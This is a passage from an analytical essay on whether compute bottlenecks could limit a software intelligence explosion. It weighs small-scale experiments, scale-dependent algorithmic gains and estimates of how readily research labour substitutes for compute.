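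Gundlach's own results are of the predictable kind. The researchers ran their final experiments in three days on eight processors of an older type, and the transformer's growing lead was already clear in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. They warn, though, that such innovations may look modest at small scale, and that some may start out worse than the method they eventually beat. They also knew which architecture to test, whereas a researcher with a thousand untried ideas would have to measure a slope for each. If loss falls as C^−0.05, a 1.05-fold gain in compute efficiency lowers the removable loss by only about a quarter of one percent, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

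Small experiments can also make ideas look better than they are at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as quoted in Anson Ho's 2026 review of software progress for Epoch AI. Developers have to run larger tests to weed these out, even if they never miss a good idea. Fitted curves don't always help. In one of the reversals described earlier, Xiao's curves put the crossover at more than ten times the compute at which it actually happened.

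We can't tell from published results how often small experiments miss a method that would work in a large model, because developers rarely scale up an idea that did badly in a small one. A fair test would be to forecast the gains from several dozen methods at 10²² operations using runs of at most 10¹⁹, register the forecasts, and then train all of the methods at the larger size, including those that looked useless. The number of good methods that the forecasts missed would show how far AI research can rely on small experiments.

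### How close to the frontier experiments must be

Experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run can be adequate even if those a hundred-millionth the size are too small. The bottleneck argument therefore requires the stronger claim that researchers must keep their experiments at a roughly fixed fraction of the size of frontier runs as those runs grow.

Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell a great deal. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

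Josephson partly agrees, but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company is now enormous by the standards of a few years ago. An experiment on a few hundred modern processors uses far less compute than a frontier run, but may be large enough to reveal gains that grow with scale. On this view, companies don't need constant frontier runs, but they do need much more compute than an outside researcher has.

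Gundlach's findings weaken Davidson's historical argument in another way. If a few old advances became more valuable as budgets grew, measured efficiency would have kept rising even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers, over which the researchers assume a constant twofold gain. A steady historical trend is therefore weak evidence that the scarcity of large experiments did no harm.

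Davidson also points out that better algorithms let a company run more experiments with the same compute. If a method halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, the company can run twice as many experiments at that capability. The extra experiments help only if experiments at that capability remain informative. If the company instead uses the improvement to train a more capable frontier model, it can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

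Companies could largely settle from their own records whether experiments must grow as fast as frontier training runs. For each change that went into a frontier recipe, they could divide the compute of the largest test they ran before adopting it by the compute of the final run. If this fraction has fallen over several generations of models while the changes have worked as well as expected, experiments don't have to grow that fast. The public results from AI agents are too few to show such a trend. In one, a set of changes still worked at about 35 times the compute, and in another, a method failed on a production model.

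### Whether labour can replace compute

A company with millions of automated researchers could design its experiments more carefully, stop hopeless runs sooner and think harder about each result. The question is how much compute this would save. Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. A common formula for research effort is

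F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is research compute, L is research labour and γ sets the weight of compute. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can raise research effort without limit. If σ is below 1 they are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort however much labour there is. With equal weights, and with today's inputs and effort set to 1, the formula gives

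| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.71 | Effort if σ = 0.83 | Effort if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 19.9 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

Small differences in σ hardly matter at first but decide how far the acceleration can go.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from how compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If the relative wage doubles and a company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

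They then assumed that researchers need near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

The same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of an operation halves, and frontier runs become eight times larger. A company responds by giving each researcher eight times as much compute. Measured in operations, the price of compute relative to wages has halved and its use per researcher has risen eightfold, so σ is 3. But a frontier-sized experiment now costs four times as much, and each researcher still gets the same number of them, so σ is 0 when compute is measured in those experiments.

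Whitfill and Wu calculate the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x is the benefit of being able to extrapolate. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier's compute is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. A constant x has no effect on their estimates or on whether an explosion can happen, since it multiplies every year's experiments equally. A rising x would matter, because researchers who learned to extrapolate from ever smaller runs would get more experiments from the same hardware. For this argument, then, how well proxies work today is less important than whether automated researchers could keep improving them.

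The estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the estimate of −0.10 depends only on how headcount changed. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too, since calculating compute prices differently reduced it to 0.89, just below 1.

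The choice between the two versions greatly affects whether an explosion is possible in Whitfill and Wu's model. With σ above 1, an explosion is possible if better algorithms speed up research faster than new ideas become harder to find. With σ below 1, an explosion is possible only if proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

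Davidson thinks σ is probably between about 0.83 and 1 for AI research. Most economic estimates are lower, but they come from industries such as manufacturing, where labour varied by perhaps a factor of two relative to capital, whereas automating research could multiply labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson finds it hard to believe that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold, as a σ of 0.71 implies, and expects compute to have little effect until a late stage of an explosion. That expectation seems a little optimistic given the table, where a thousand times the labour at a σ of 0.83 already gives only a third of the effort that a σ of 1 would.

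Better spending data from the companies would also help. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Even accurate figures would make it hard to separate the effects of staff and compute, because companies hire staff and buy processors at the same time and for the same reasons. A company could get better evidence of cause and effect by randomly giving some research teams more compute and others more AI assistance, then comparing the gains they find at the same target scale.

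### Gains that need a large run to use

When gains grow with scale, a lack of compute could hold back progress even if researchers predicted every gain perfectly. Suppose they know that a method has a gain of 2 at 10²⁶ operations and 5 at 10²⁸. A company limited to runs of 10²⁶ operations would still get a gain of only 2, however much it researched the method.

Economic models often leave out one of these limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers as three separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute for running automated researchers and leaves experiments and training to future work.

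In the 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Faster progress than earlier studies assumed would make an explosion more likely, because it suggests that research effort produces more progress. But if much of the progress came from using larger budgets, those studies overestimated how much research effort contributed. Ho thinks an explosion is less likely on balance than it seemed before the review, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year at around 15%. Davidson gives roughly the same outcome, without new hardware, a 10% to 40% chance.

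Ho is also wary of the evidence for gains that grow with scale, because it relies on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent gains do. Automated researchers may also be particularly well suited to improving data. Patel and Han report a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones an AI system could find by training on different versions of the data and comparing the results.

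Forethought's *Notes* adds a reason why gains that grow with scale could even make an explosion more likely. Each increase in budgets may open up methods that were useless before, and researchers have had little time to explore the newest ones. Automated researchers who started with today's hardware might find many of these methods without more hardware. The past rate of progress in small models would then be a poor guide to what automated researchers could achieve.

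That past rate can at least be measured. In Patel and Han's experiments, which used at most 10¹⁹ operations per run, model recipes and data together became about 1.57 times as efficient each year from 2019 to 2025. This is far below Ho's tenfold estimate, but the comparison is loose because Ho also counts post-training and Patel and Han used fairly easy benchmarks. Repeating the experiments at 10²¹ or 10²² operations, with the same recipes, datasets and tests, would show how much of the difference comes from scale.
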